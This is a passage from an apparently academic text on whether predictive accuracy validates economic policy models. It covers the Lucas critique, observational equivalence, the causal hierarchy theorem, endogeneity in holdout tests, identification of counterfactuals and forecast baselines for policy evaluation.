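Grossman, building on work by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon, applies the critique to this remedy too, because the remedy assumes that people expect each new rule to be permanent. The engineering students respond to both the current cost of their studies and the cost they expect next year. With a₂ = 3 and a₁ = 1, a permanent rise of 1 in the normal cost reduces the number of graduates by 3 − 1 = 2. If students expect half of the rise to be gone by next year, it reduces the number by 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. So even an economist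 with the correct behavioural parameters needs to know how long people think the regime will last. The size of such shifts in real economies is an empirical question, which these examples cannot settle.

### Two theories with the same forecasts

*The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (Sargent, 1975) argues that data from a single policy regime cannot show whether expectations matter. Sargent gives a plainer version of the argument in *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality*.

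The dispute was about whether a central bank can steady the economy by responding to its recent performance. To see the argument in a small example, let y be output and m money growth, both measured as deviations from normal. The bank tightens after a boom, with some randomness ε:

mₜ = −0.4yₜ₋₁ + εₜ.

A Keynesian economist believes that money growth affects output whether or not people expect it:

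yₜ = 0.5mₜ + 0.8yₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

A new classical economist believes that only unexpected money growth does:

yₜ = 0.5(mₜ − Eₜ₋₁mₜ) + 0.6yₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

Here Eₜ₋₁mₜ is the money growth that people in period t−1 expect for period t, which under the bank's rule is −0.4yₜ₋₁. Substituting this into the new classical equation adds 0.2yₜ₋₁ to the existing 0.6yₜ₋₁, which gives the Keynesian equation. The errors uₜ are identical in every period, so the two equations forecast equally well on any holdout from this regime. Sargent shows that, under very general conditions, both kinds of equation exist for any two series generated under one policy regime, although they may need more lags than the equations here.

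The economists nevertheless give the bank different advice. Suppose the combined shock, 0.5εₜ + uₜ, has a variance of 1. Both agree that under the current rule, output follows yₜ = 0.6yₜ₋₁ plus the shock, so its variance is 1/(1 − 0.6²), or about 1.56. The Keynesian recommends responding four times as strongly, with mₜ = −1.6yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, which cancels the 0.8yₜ₋₁ term and lowers the variance of output to 1. The new classical economist thinks people will expect the stronger response, so output will behave as before and its variance will stay at 1.56. On this view, no rule that responds to past output is better than any other.

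Data generated under one rule contain no evidence about which equation would still hold if the bank changed its rule. Salih Neftci and Sargent therefore looked for a change of rule in American data. They found a break in monetary policy in 1965 and tested whether each type of equation had stayed the same across it. At the 5% level, they rejected stability for the Keynesian type (p = 0.002) but narrowly failed to reject it for the new classical type (p = 0.062). Testing across a break after 1929 gave similar results. Sargent calls this evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular". Grossman adds that the test assumes people in each period expected the current regime to be permanent.

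Beyer and Farmer (2003), in *Identifying the Monetary Transmission Mechanism using Structural Breaks*, used changes in American monetary policy to estimate part of the economy's structure. But they show that in a model of unemployment, inflation and interest rates, even a clear change in the policy rule alone cannot identify the effect of unemployment on inflation.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

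Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove a general counterpart to Sargent's result in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Their result applies to structural causal models, which consist of background variables with a probability distribution and, for every other variable, a function that determines its value. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they sort questions about such a model into three layers.

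| Layer | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What goes with what? | Do patients who took the drug survive more often? |
| Intervention | What happens if someone acts? | How many patients would survive if everyone took it? |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened instead? | Would the untreated patients who died have survived with it? |

The answers can differ sharply. In one of their examples, the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who took a drug than among those who did not. Yet 25% of all patients would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if no one did. Doctors had been giving the drug to the patients who could benefit from it. A model fitted to these records would correctly predict higher survival for patients who took the drug, and it would stay accurate as long as doctors prescribed in the same way. If a health ministry relied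 on that model to justify treating everyone, survival would be 15 percentage points lower than if it banned the drug.

According to the causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every structural causal model there is another that agrees with it on every question in one layer but disagrees on some question in a higher layer. As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the theorem, the exceptions form a set of measure zero, as a line does in a plane. Between the association and intervention layers there are no exceptions, because *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without further assumptions, the distribution of the observed variables never determines the effects of all interventions.

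A held-out score belongs to the association layer because it can be calculated from the joint distribution of the observed variables under the existing regime. The effect of imposing a policy belongs to the intervention layer. The no-intervention baseline for people whom a policy reached belongs to the counterfactual layer because it describes what would have happened to them if they had not received the policy.

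The theorem does not give the size of the disagreement. The rival model might differ only on a question no one is asking, or by too little to matter. The theorem also applies only to an analyst who has nothing but data. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that partial knowledge of the mechanism, such as which variables influence which, can sometimes make a policy's effect identifiable.

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) put a lower limit on the error for a narrower class of models. If two models fit all the data a regime can produce but disagree about 40% of the interventions under consideration, any model the analyst chooses must disagree with at least one of them on at least 20% of the interventions. If that one is true, the analyst is wrong about at least that share, and more data from the same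 regime cannot lower that minimum.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also tested image-recognition networks on pictures of digits whose ink colour was correlated with their size. After training on 60,000 pictures, the networks made no errors on held-out ones. But when the researchers edited individual digits, the networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes in 26% of cases.

### When a holdout favours the wrong model

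In Sargent's example, the right theory and the wrong one forecast equally well. Ebbes, Papies and van Heerde (2011) found that the right model can even forecast worse than a wrong one. Their marketing article, *The sense and non-sense of holdout sample validation in the presence of endogeneity*, concerns models of how sales respond to variables such as price.

Let x be a product's price and y its sales, both measured from their averages, and suppose that

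y = −2x + e,

where e stands for demand conditions that the analyst cannot observe. Shopkeepers charge more when they expect strong demand, so price is endogenous. Let x and e each have a variance of 1 and let their covariance be 0.5. In a large sample, the least-squares slope is the covariance of price and sales divided by the variance of price:

(−2 × 1 + 0.5)/1 = −1.5.

The estimate is too close to zero because prices tend to be high when demand is strong, which hides part of the drop in sales that high prices cause. An analyst can correct this with an instrumental variable, such as the wholesale cost, that moves the price but is unrelated to demand conditions. Comparing how sales and prices each vary with the wholesale cost gives the correct slope of −2.

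An analyst who predicts held-out sales with a slope of b makes an error of

y − bx = e − (2 + b)x.

If shopkeepers set the held-out prices in the same way as before, the expected squared error is therefore

1 + (2 + b)² − 2(2 + b) × 0.5.

If someone sets the held-out prices at random, price and demand no longer covary, and the last term disappears. The scores for three slopes are:

| Slope | Squared error, prices set as before | Squared error, prices set at random |
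|---|---|---|
| −2 (correct) | 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 (least squares) | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 |

As long as shopkeepers keep setting prices as before, the biased slope of −1.5 forecasts better than the correct slope of −2, because it also captures the tendency for prices to be high when demand is strong. Any slope between −2 and −1 forecasts better than the correct one, and a slope of −1, half the correct value, forecasts equally well. In general, the mean squared error of least squares is lower by the squared covariance of x and e divided by the variance of x, and this gap does not shrink as the sample grows.

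Suppose the government then imposes a tax that adds 1 to the price whatever the state of demand. Sales fall by 2, but the model that forecast better on the holdout predicts a fall of 1.5. If the holdout had used random prices, the model that better predicts the effect of the tax would have ranked first instead.

The failure in this example is not a case of the Lucas critique, because nobody changes their behaviour in response to what they expect from policy. Balke and Pearl (1995), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, make the same distinction. Governments set taxes in response to economic indicators and political pressure, so taxation is endogenous in past data, but it becomes exogenous when an analyst asks what a particular tax decision would do. Balke and Pearl point out that regressions on past policy can fail for this reason even in physical systems, which have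 no expectations to shift. For example, a driver who keeps to 80 km/h presses the pedal harder uphill. Records of the trip would show the pedal moving while the speed stayed the same, and a model in which the pedal had no effect on speed would predict the rest of the trip very well.

### The marketing papers that ran this test

Ebbes and colleagues say that holdout tests of models corrected for endogeneity are quite common in academic marketing research. Their web appendix lists a sample of 26 such papers published between 1990 and 2010. Price is the most common source of endogeneity, in 11 of the papers. Others deal with advertising, shelf space, loyalty programmes and drug companies' sales visits to doctors.

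Many researchers took success on held-out data as support for their model. In a 2009 paper on sales visits, Dong, Manchanda and Chintagunta compared a model that allows for firms' strategic behaviour with one that ignores it. The held-out quarter had a higher likelihood under the strategic model, so they suggested that this model captured the process behind the data much better. Besanko, Gupta and Jain (1998) were more careful. Their model had mixed success in predicting brands' market shares, and they noted that biased least-squares estimates often predict just as well as more sophisticated ones.

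In several of the papers, the corrected model forecast better. This does not contradict the result, which compares two estimates of the same equation. The papers often compared models that also differed in other ways, such as in their predictors or in how much variation between customers they allowed, and those differences may explain the better forecasts. Some papers in the sample used simple benchmarks, such as a moving average, instead of comparing a corrected model with an uncorrected version.

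The appendix shows that the result also holds for a nonlinear model, using simulated data on yes-or-no choices. On an ordinary holdout, the mean squared error was 0.09 for the uncorrected model and 0.11 for the corrected one. When the held-out explanatory variable was exogenous, the errors were 0.18 for the uncorrected model and 0.17 for the corrected one. Adding the instrument as a predictor to both models makes their errors on an ordinary holdout equal, so that test still does not favor the corrected model.

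Ebbes and colleagues recommend validating on an exogenous holdout sample if the aim is to estimate effects correctly. Price experiments are the obvious source, but panel data can sometimes substitute. Suppose price is endogenous only because some shops are in richer areas, where they charge more and also sell more. Subtracting each shop's own averages from its held-out prices and sales removes this permanent difference, and the model with the correct slope then predicts the transformed data best. If shopkeepers also adjust prices to weekly changes in demand, the transformed prices are still endogenous and the test can still mislead. The analyst therefore has to know where the endogeneity comes from before choosing the holdout, because it can't be learned from the holdout itself.

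### Why accuracy still counts for something

Accuracy is therefore not sufficient to validate a policy model, but it is still informative. Data from one regime cannot separate Sargent's two economists, but they can rule out a third who believes that yₜ = 0.5mₜ + 0.2yₜ₋₁ + uₜ and whose forecasts are worse than theirs. In the money example, the regression's slope of 0.5 is the true response to a surprise, so a central bank could use it to correctly predict the effect of letting money grow by 3% for one quarter, without warning and without changing the average growth rate of 2%.

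The equivalence between the theories in Sargent's result also depends on both economists being free to choose their coefficients and lags to fit the data. If theory or outside evidence fixed the Keynesian's coefficient on past output at, say, 0.7, the two equations would forecast differently, and we could tell them apart using held-out data. Beyer and Farmer cite work by Hashem Pesaran that makes a similar point about knowing in advance how many lags matter.

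Ebbes and colleagues' result means that an analyst cannot simply prefer the more accurate of two models, but the size of the gap between their scores is still informative. If ρ is the correlation between price and unobserved demand, the correct model's expected squared error on a same-regime holdout is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of least squares. In the example, ρ is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.33. Suppose a corrected model's error were four times that of least squares. The correction could be right only if ρ were about 0.87, which would mean that shopkeepers' prices followed demand very closely. Someone who knows how shopkeepers set prices may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

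The value of a forecast score as evidence also depends on what changed during the period it covers. Haavelmo thought that persistence and autonomy would be closely linked if researchers looked for, and found, relations that survive the changes most likely to occur. Twenty years of accurate forecasts spanning several changes in tax law are therefore better evidence that a model can simulate another tax change than twenty years of equally accurate forecasts under a single law.

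## When predictive success does narrow down policy effects

### Marschak's maxim

How much of a model an analyst has to get right depends on the policy question. Marschak (1953) made this point in *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* with the example of a monopolist who pays a tax on each unit sold. Suppose, for illustration, that the monopolist can sell q units at a price of a − q, and that each unit costs c to make and t in tax. The most profitable output is then

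q = (a − c − t)/2.

If the firm sold 40 units a day without a tax and 38 with a tax of 4, each extra unit of tax lowers output by half a unit, so an analyst can predict sales of 35 at a tax of 10. The analyst doesn't need to know a and c separately, because sales depend only on the difference between them. But to predict sales under a price cap of 50, the analyst needs to know a, because buyers would want a − 50 units, and c, to tell whether the firm would still find it worthwhile to sell.

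Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, calls the general idea Marschak's maxim. Many policy questions require only combinations of parameters that stay the same when the policy changes, and these combinations are often much easier to identify than the separate parameters. In Galiani and Pantano's example from labour economics, a researcher can use exogenous variation in wages to learn how wages affect hours of work, without estimating preferences. The researcher may need the full model to predict the response to a new income tax with complicated brackets.

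The maxim reduces what predictive accuracy has to establish. If the analyst's formula also predicts output correctly at taxes of 2 and 6, that is good evidence for its prediction at a tax of 10, whatever the values of a and c, but hardly any evidence about the effect of a price cap.

### Turning a subsidy into a change in income and wages

The argument that Todd and Wolpin used for Progresa, in which a subsidised family faces the same choices as an unsubsidised family with a higher income and a lower child wage, is an application of the maxim. Schorfheide and Wolpin use a version in which a child divides T hours between school and work. Let m be the parents' income, w the child's hourly wage, h the hours in school and s a subsidy for each of those hours. The family can spend

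m + w(T − h) + sh = (m + sT) + (w − s)(T − h).

The right-hand side is the budget of an unsubsidised family with an income of m + sT and a child's wage of w − s. For example, a family might have 500 pesos a week, a child who could earn 10 pesos an hour for up to 40 hours, and a subsidy of 3 pesos an hour. The equivalent unsubsidised family has 620 pesos a week and a child's wage of 7 pesos an hour.

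The analyst therefore needs only one function, which gives school attendance for each combination of income and wage. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, estimate it without choosing a formula for the family's preferences. They treat a child as either in school or at work for the whole period, and they proceed as follows:

1. For each unsubsidised child, add the subsidy the child would be eligible for to the family's income and subtract it from the child's potential wage.
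2. Find other unsubsidised children whose family incomes and wages are close to these new values, and average their attendance, giving more weight to the closest.
3. Subtract the first child's actual attendance.
4. Average the differences over all the children.

The result is a prediction for a subsidy that nobody in the data received, which they could then compare with Progresa's experimental results.

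Here, held-out accuracy bears directly on the policy question, because the analyst can use data without the subsidy to test the same function that predicts outcomes with it. The subsidy moves families towards higher incomes and lower child wages, so the function has to be accurate at those incomes and wages, which average accuracy doesn't establish.

The data may also contain nobody in that region. In the Mexican villages, the monthly wage that Todd and Wolpin use as a child's potential earnings ranged from 330 to 1,320 pesos, with a median of 550. A girl in ninth grade was eligible for 255 pesos a month. If the subsidy were 50% larger and her village paid the median wage, she would have to be matched with girls who could earn only about 168 pesos, far below the lowest wage in any village. For the actual subsidy, about a tenth of the children aged 12 to 15 had no adequate matches. For the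 larger one, the share was 64% for boys and 38% for girls. To predict outcomes for those children, an analyst has to choose a formula for preferences, and the formula's accuracy elsewhere is weaker evidence that those predictions are right.

The equivalence can also fail for reasons unrelated to the range of the data. Suppose a child can stay at home without working. In the earlier example, the family has an income of 100 pesos, a child's wage of 40 and a subsidy of 15. If the child is idle, the family has 100 pesos, because the subsidy is paid only for attendance. The supposedly equivalent family, with an income of 115 and a wage of 25, has 115 pesos when its child is idle. The two families now face different options, so they may choose differently. Todd and Wolpin show that the analyst then needs a specific formula for preferences. The same is generally true of a subsidy that pays more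 in the second year to children who also attended in the first, because no change in income and wages can reproduce that bonus.

Data on unsubsidised families cannot show stigma, but stigma breaks the equivalence only if it affects the choice, as when families feel ashamed only if they collect the money. If the programme makes each eligible family feel better or worse by the same amount whatever the family decides, the feeling doesn't affect the prediction, because it doesn't change which option is best.

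Finally, the families the analyst compares must have similar preferences. If villages with low wages also have better teachers, attendance there will be higher for a reason a subsidy would not reproduce. The analyst could then overstate the subsidy's effect and still predict attendance very accurately in new villages of the same kind, for the reason Ebbes and colleagues identified in sales data.

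### Identified counterfactuals in unidentified models

The maxim also applies to dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person or firm chooses among a few options in each period and considers how today's choice affects later ones. Even unlimited data on choices do not identify all the payoffs in such a model without further assumptions, so researchers usually fix the payoff of one option, often at zero. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, derive conditions under which a counterfactual is identified even when some of the payoffs are not. They illustrate these conditions with firms entering and leaving a market and with farmers choosing how to use their land, and find both identified and unidentified counterfactuals in each setting.

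A small example of a shop shows how this can happen. Its owner pays an entry cost to open, a running cost in every year of business and receives a resale value on closing. Money received a year from now is worth 0.9 times as much as money today. Two economists disagree about the costs:

| | First economist | Second economist |
|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 20 | 30 |
| Yearly running cost | 3 | 2 |
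| Resale value | 0 | 10 |

A shop that opens for one year costs 20 + 3 = 23 according to the first economist and 30 + 2 − 0.9 × 10 = 23 according to the second. The totals also agree for any other number of years. Both economists therefore predict the same openings and closings at every level of revenue, so data on those decisions cannot show which of them is right.

If the government offers a grant of 5 to every new shop, both economists subtract 5 from the same total and predict the same response, so the effect of the grant is identified even though the costs are not. If the government instead offers to pay 20% of the entry cost, the first economist expects a grant of 4 and the second a grant of 6, so their predictions differ. Their predictions also differ if the interest rate falls. If next year's money is worth 0.95 times today's, the first economist calculates that a one-year shop still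 costs 23, while the second calculates 22.5.

Policies that change how conditions evolve over time are another common source of disagreement between models that match the same behaviour, as Norets and Tang (2014) show in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*. Suppose the second economist thinks that entry costs and resale values are both 10 higher than the first believes, but only in booms. To match the same behaviour, the second economist must assume lower running costs in booms and correspondingly higher ones in slumps. The size of the reduction in booms depends on how long they last. If a boom has an 80% chance of continuing for another year and the discount factor is 0.9, the reduction is 10 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.8. If a policy raised that chance to 90%, matching the first model would require a reduction of 1.9, but the second model would still use 2.8, so the two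 would no longer predict the same behaviour.

A useful step in validation is to identify the rival models that fit the same choices and check whether they predict different effects for the policy. If they all predict the same effect, as they do for the fixed grant, evidence that the model predicts choices well is also evidence about the policy's effect. This check requires algebra but no additional data, and it is only as good as the assumptions the rivals share. Both economists, for example, assume the owner is forward-looking and discounts next year's money by a factor of 0.9.

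### How far a counterfactual can move while the model still fits

An unidentified counterfactual may still be confined to a narrow range. Christensen and Connault (2023), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, show how to calculate that range when the doubtful assumption is about the distribution of an unobserved variable, such as tastes. Researchers often choose a normal or logistic distribution to simplify the calculations. Christensen and Connault keep the rest of the model, let the distribution depart from the chosen one by a limited amount, and require the model to still match the data. They then find the smallest and largest values of the counterfactual consistent with these conditions. Although infinitely many distributions are possible, they reduce the search to an optimisation problem with a finite number of unknowns.

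In a simplified school example, each family values its child's schooling at v pesos and sends the child to school if v is at least the wage the child would give up. The wage is 40 pesos in every village, and 60% of children attend. An analyst wants to predict attendance under a subsidy of 15 pesos, which lowers the net cost of attending to 25. If v is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30, its mean must be about 47.6 to match the 60%, and predicted attendance with the subsidy is 77%.

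But the data show only that 60% of families have a v of at least 40. They contain no information about how the other 40% are divided between families just below 40, whom the subsidy would persuade, and families below 25, whom it would not. The following ranges come from applying Christensen and Connault's approach to this example, with relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, as the distance from the normal distribution:

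| Largest permitted distance | Lowest attendance with the subsidy | Highest attendance with the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 77% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 91% |
| No limit | 60% | 100% |

Every distribution behind these figures implies attendance of exactly 60% without the subsidy, so all of them would score the same on a holdout sample collected without the subsidy, however large. The analyst has to use other knowledge to decide how far tastes might plausibly depart from a normal distribution. If even small departures produce a wide range of predictions, the prediction depends mainly on the assumed shape.

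Different data could shrink the range. If attendance were 73% in a village where the wage was 25 and tastes were the same, the analyst would know that 73% of families have a v of at least 25, and the prediction would no longer depend on the shape of the distribution. Todd and Wolpin's method uses wage variation in the same way. Christensen and Connault apply their own method to models of marriage and of dynamic choice, where the links between assumptions and predictions are much harder to see.

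### Looking for relations that hold in every regime

So far, theory has told the analyst which relation should survive a change of policy. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) introduced in *Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction*, uses data from several regimes to look for such relations. It rests on the idea that if an analyst includes all the direct causes of an outcome, the relation between those causes and the outcome stays the same wherever the regimes differ only in other parts of the system. In its basic linear form, the algorithm is:

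1. Take every possible set of predictors, including the empty set.
2. For each set, regress the outcome on those predictors and test whether the coefficients and the variance of the errors are the same in every regime.
3. Keep the sets that pass.
4. Report only the predictors that appear in every set that passed.

To see why the last step matters, let y be school attendance, w the child's wage and h hours of paid work, all measured from their averages. Suppose that

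y = −2w + e and h = −y + u,

where e and u are independent and each has a variance of 1. High wages reduce attendance, and children who attend less work more. The variance of wages is 1 in region A and 4 in region B, and nothing else differs. In large samples, the regressions give these results:

| Predictors of attendance | Region A | Region B | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error variance 5 | error variance 17 | No |
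| Hours | −0.83h | −0.94h | No |
| Wage | −2w, error variance 1 | −2w, error variance 1 | Yes |
| Wage and hours | −w − 0.5h, error variance 0.5 | −w − 0.5h, error variance 0.5 | Yes |

The most accurate regression uses both predictors. It has half the error variance of the regression on wages alone and is equally accurate in both regions, so it would predict best on a different-regime holdout. But it is misleading about policy. If the government paid children to work fewer hours without otherwise changing their families' decisions about school, attendance would stay the same, whereas the regression implies that it would rise. An analyst who took the coefficient on wages as their total effect would also get half the true figure. The algorithm reports only the wage, because it is the only predictor that appears in both of the sets that passed.

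A third region could reveal the flaw in the more accurate regression. If hours of work there varied more for reasons unrelated to school, so that u had a variance of 3, the coefficient on hours would be −0.25 instead of −0.5, and the regression would fail the test. Data from many regimes are therefore much more useful if the regimes differ in ways that change the regression's coefficients. A single region with a different labour market for children would help here, whereas more regions that differed only in wages would not.

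Peters and colleagues prove that if each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a stable relation, the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of reporting a predictor that is not a direct cause. The proof assumes that the measured predictors include the outcome's direct causes, that no hidden influence affects both those causes and the outcome, and that no regime changes the outcome's own equation. A publicity campaign for schooling in region B would violate the last assumption, and typically no set of predictors would then pass. When regimes barely differ, many sets pass. The algorithm reports only the predictors common to all of them, so it may report nothing.

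### What success under many shifts implies

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a stronger connection between performance and causal knowledge. They consider an agent, human or artificial, whose payoff depends on its decision and on the state of its environment. Someone changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent decides again. The agent's regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. They prove that if regret is low under a large enough set of such changes, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its payoff. If regret is zero, the model is exact. The result holds for almost all environments of the kind they study.

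Their proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. For example, suppose an agent wins a prize for guessing correctly whether a crop will fail. An experimenter announces that the irrigation will be off with probability q, and that otherwise the crop is certain to succeed. The best guess is failure if q times the probability of failure without irrigation is more than one half. If the agent switches from guessing success to guessing failure when q passes 0.625, it must be acting as if the probability of failure without irrigation were 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. This is the effect of an intervention, and the experimenter has learned it without turning off the irrigation. The experimenter can repeat the exercise with other changes to recover the other probabilities and the causal links between the variables.

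This result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, by which observational data alone do not determine the effects of interventions, because success under many interventions is much more demanding than success on data from one regime. It is also more demanding than any test that an economist is likely to run. A model of school attendance would have to perform well after changes to wages, incomes, school quality and anything else that matters, both separately and in combination. Testing it on two or three past reforms would fall far short of this. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environmental variables that determine its payoff. This assumption suits a forecaster better than a government, which usually makes policy to change those variables.

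In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) show how far accurate prediction can fall short of this standard. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on the paths of planets in solar systems simulated using Newton's law of gravitation. It predicted the planets' next positions very accurately, including in solar systems it had not seen. To test whether it had learned anything like Newton's law, they trained it further on a small number of examples to predict forces instead of positions. Its force predictions were poor. The formula they fitted to these predictions made no physical sense, and different samples of solar systems produced different formulas.

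The result is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, because the network only had to continue orbits that all followed the same law. It had apparently learned shortcuts good enough for that task. The experiment also gives reason to doubt that a sufficiently large and varied dataset will force a model to learn the underlying mechanism. The solar systems differed, but the network could predict all of them without representing forces in a form it could apply to a new question.

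### How economic and machine-learning models transfer

Whether structural models do better when conditions change is partly an empirical question. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) studied it in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, using experimental data on 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. Participants stated the sum of money they valued as much as a given lottery. The researchers compared two economic theories of choice under risk, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, with two machine-learning methods, random forests and kernel regression. Prospect theory allows for people weighting probabilities unevenly and treating losses differently from gains.

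Under tenfold cross-validation within single groups, each machine-learning method had a lower error than the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but the margin was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% higher than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% higher.

Andrews and colleagues then estimated each model on one group and used it to predict the answers of another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of groups. For each model, they calculated an interval that should contain the error in a new group at least 86% of the time. The intervals overlap, but their upper ends are about twice as high for the machine-learning methods as for the economic models. The machine-learning methods often predicted well in new groups, but their largest errors were much larger than those of the economic models. Wu (2026) reports the same results in the newest version of the study, which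 is part of the dissertation *Computational Methods in Economics*, and describes the evidence as suggestive.

Further tests suggest that the flexible methods did worse because the lotteries differed, rather than because the methods overfitted to the quirks of each group. In one of the papers, people in 30 countries were asked about almost exactly the same lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues transferred models between those countries, the intervals for the two kinds of model were practically indistinguishable. When they instead trained the models on one lottery and tested them on another, the economic models did much better.

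The machine-learning methods therefore struggled more with new lotteries than with new people. Suppose a person values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility theory can match this value by assuming a certain degree of risk aversion, and a decision tree can match it by predicting $3 for every lottery. If the person then values a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10 at $11, expected utility theory predicts just under $11, but the decision tree still predicts $3. In the real data, the random forest did worst when all its training lotteries had the same pair of prizes. Its error then averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times for the other training groups.

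A new lottery resembles a subsidy in Todd and Wolpin's method because both give people options that may be rare or absent in the data. The experiments therefore support the view that theory helps when a policy moves people to unfamiliar incomes and prices. They are less informative about policies that change how people respond to the same options, as a change in expectations does in Lucas's examples. The advantage of theory also depends on how varied the data are. It shrank when Andrews and colleagues trained the models on three groups instead of one.

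Researchers usually use cross-validation to choose the settings of machine-learning methods, such as the size of the trees in a random forest. Andrews and colleagues also found that settings chosen by cross-validation within the training group gave worse predictions for other groups than the default settings did.

The guarantee behind their intervals requires the groups to be exchangeable, meaning that the analyst has no advance reason to expect the new group to differ from the others in a particular way. As Wu notes, this rules out predictable patterns such as time trends. A policy reform usually violates the condition too, because the analyst knows which data come from before the reform and which incentives it will change. Andrews and colleagues extend the method to new groups that differ systematically from the training groups, but the analyst must then set a limit on how large the difference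 could be.

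## Forecast baselines checked with placebo dates and randomised experiments

Predictive accuracy is more relevant to a forecast baseline than to a simulated one, because a forecast baseline only has to continue the path outcomes were already on. But the analyst can measure its accuracy only on data from before the policy, and the baseline has to be right afterwards.

### The forecast error becomes the error in the effect

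Suppose a new electricity tariff starts on 1 June, and an analyst has weekly meter readings for a group of households. For each household after 1 June, let Y be its observed use, Y(0) its use without the tariff and F the forecast. The estimated effect is the average of Y − F. Adding and subtracting Y(0) gives

average of (Y − F) = average of (Y − Y(0)) + average of (Y(0) − F).

The average of Y − Y(0) is the true effect on these households, and the average of Y(0) − F is the average forecast error. The error in the estimated effect therefore equals the average forecast error after the intervention, whatever model produced the forecasts. Nobody can calculate this error, because Y(0) is unobserved after 1 June. An analyst who defends a baseline by its accuracy uses errors from before that date as a guide to errors after it.

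The average error matters here, but most accuracy scores average the squared errors. Suppose the tariff lowers weekly use by 5 kWh per household in 1,000 households, so the true effect is −5. One analyst's forecasts are noisy but unbiased. Another's are usually closer but are 3 kWh too low on average. Errors are independent across households.

| | Noisy forecasts | Low forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (root-mean-square) error per household | 10 | 4 |
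| Average error | 0 | 3 |
| Estimated effect | about −5 | about −2 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 0.3 | 0.08 |

The noisy errors mostly cancel, because the average of 1,000 of them has a standard deviation of 10/√1,000, or about 0.3. Adding more households does not reduce the bias of 3. The low forecasts would still do better on held-out data, with a mean squared error of 16 against 100, and their smaller standard error would make the wrong answer look more certain than the right one.

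Accuracy matters more when there are few units to average over. The low forecasts give the better estimate for a single household, the two methods are about equally good for ten, and the noisy forecasts are better for more than ten. A national policy with one national outcome is like the single household, so its evaluator cannot rely on errors cancelling.

Errors also don't cancel if they have a common cause. If an unusually cold month adds 3 kWh to every household's use, the average error across households is 3 kWh, even if the forecasts are unbiased over many years. Botosaru and colleagues therefore assume, in addition to unbiasedness, that no unforecastable shock hits everyone after the policy begins.

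### Choosing forecasts for their average error

Simple forecasts can be unbiased. Botosaru and colleagues prove that any weighted average of past outcomes, with weights that are fixed in advance and sum to one, is an unbiased forecast if outcomes fluctuate around a constant mean, follow a random walk or combine the two. Last year's figure and the mean of the last five years both qualify. The analyst does not have to model the fluctuations correctly.

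A steady trend, by contrast, biases forecasts that use past outcomes without adjusting for growth. In one of their simulations, outcomes for 1,000 people rise by 1 each period on average, and a policy with no effect begins after the fifth period. An analyst who forecasts the sixth period with the fifth period's outcome finds an effect of 1. An analyst who uses the mean of all five periods finds an effect of 3, because the mean is centred on the third period and misses three periods of growth. Its standard error is smaller (0.034 instead of 0.040) because averaging more data reduces noise. Fitting a straight line to each person's outcomes removes the bias and raises the standard error only to 0.044.

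A curve with more terms than the true trend also gives unbiased forecasts, but noisier ones. Adding a squared term in this simulation raises the standard error to 0.07. Because the analyst does not know the true trend, they must weigh the risk of bias against noise. Botosaru and colleagues warn that cross-validation based only on accuracy cannot settle this choice, since it may select a curve with some bias but less noise. They recommend reporting results for several trends.

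Another remedy is to subtract the bias measured before the policy. If forecasts of held-out data were 3 kWh too low before June and the bias stayed the same afterwards, the average error changes by −5 kWh, which is the true effect. Only a change in the bias would then distort the estimate. The earlier errors have to come from held-out data, because a model's errors on the data used to fit it are usually too small and often average zero by construction.

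### What past accuracy cannot rule out

Three common problems change the bias at or around the date of the policy.

A forecast baseline can be wrong if another shock coincides with the policy. *Testing the validity of machine learning counterfactual prediction methods* (Colantoni, 2023), a student project on household water use, gives the example of a drought that begins at the same time as a conservation programme. Households might save water because they are worried about the drought, or use more because their gardens are dry. Even a model that includes rainfall would probably misjudge their response if the earlier data contained no drought of similar size. Botosaru and colleagues suggest looking for another group or outcome that the shock affected and the policy did not.

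If the electricity company announces the tariff in March, some households may replace old appliances in April in anticipation. Forecasts based on data up to May then start from a level that the tariff has already lowered, so the estimated effect is too small. If the announcement date is known, the analyst can use only data from before it, but must then forecast further ahead.

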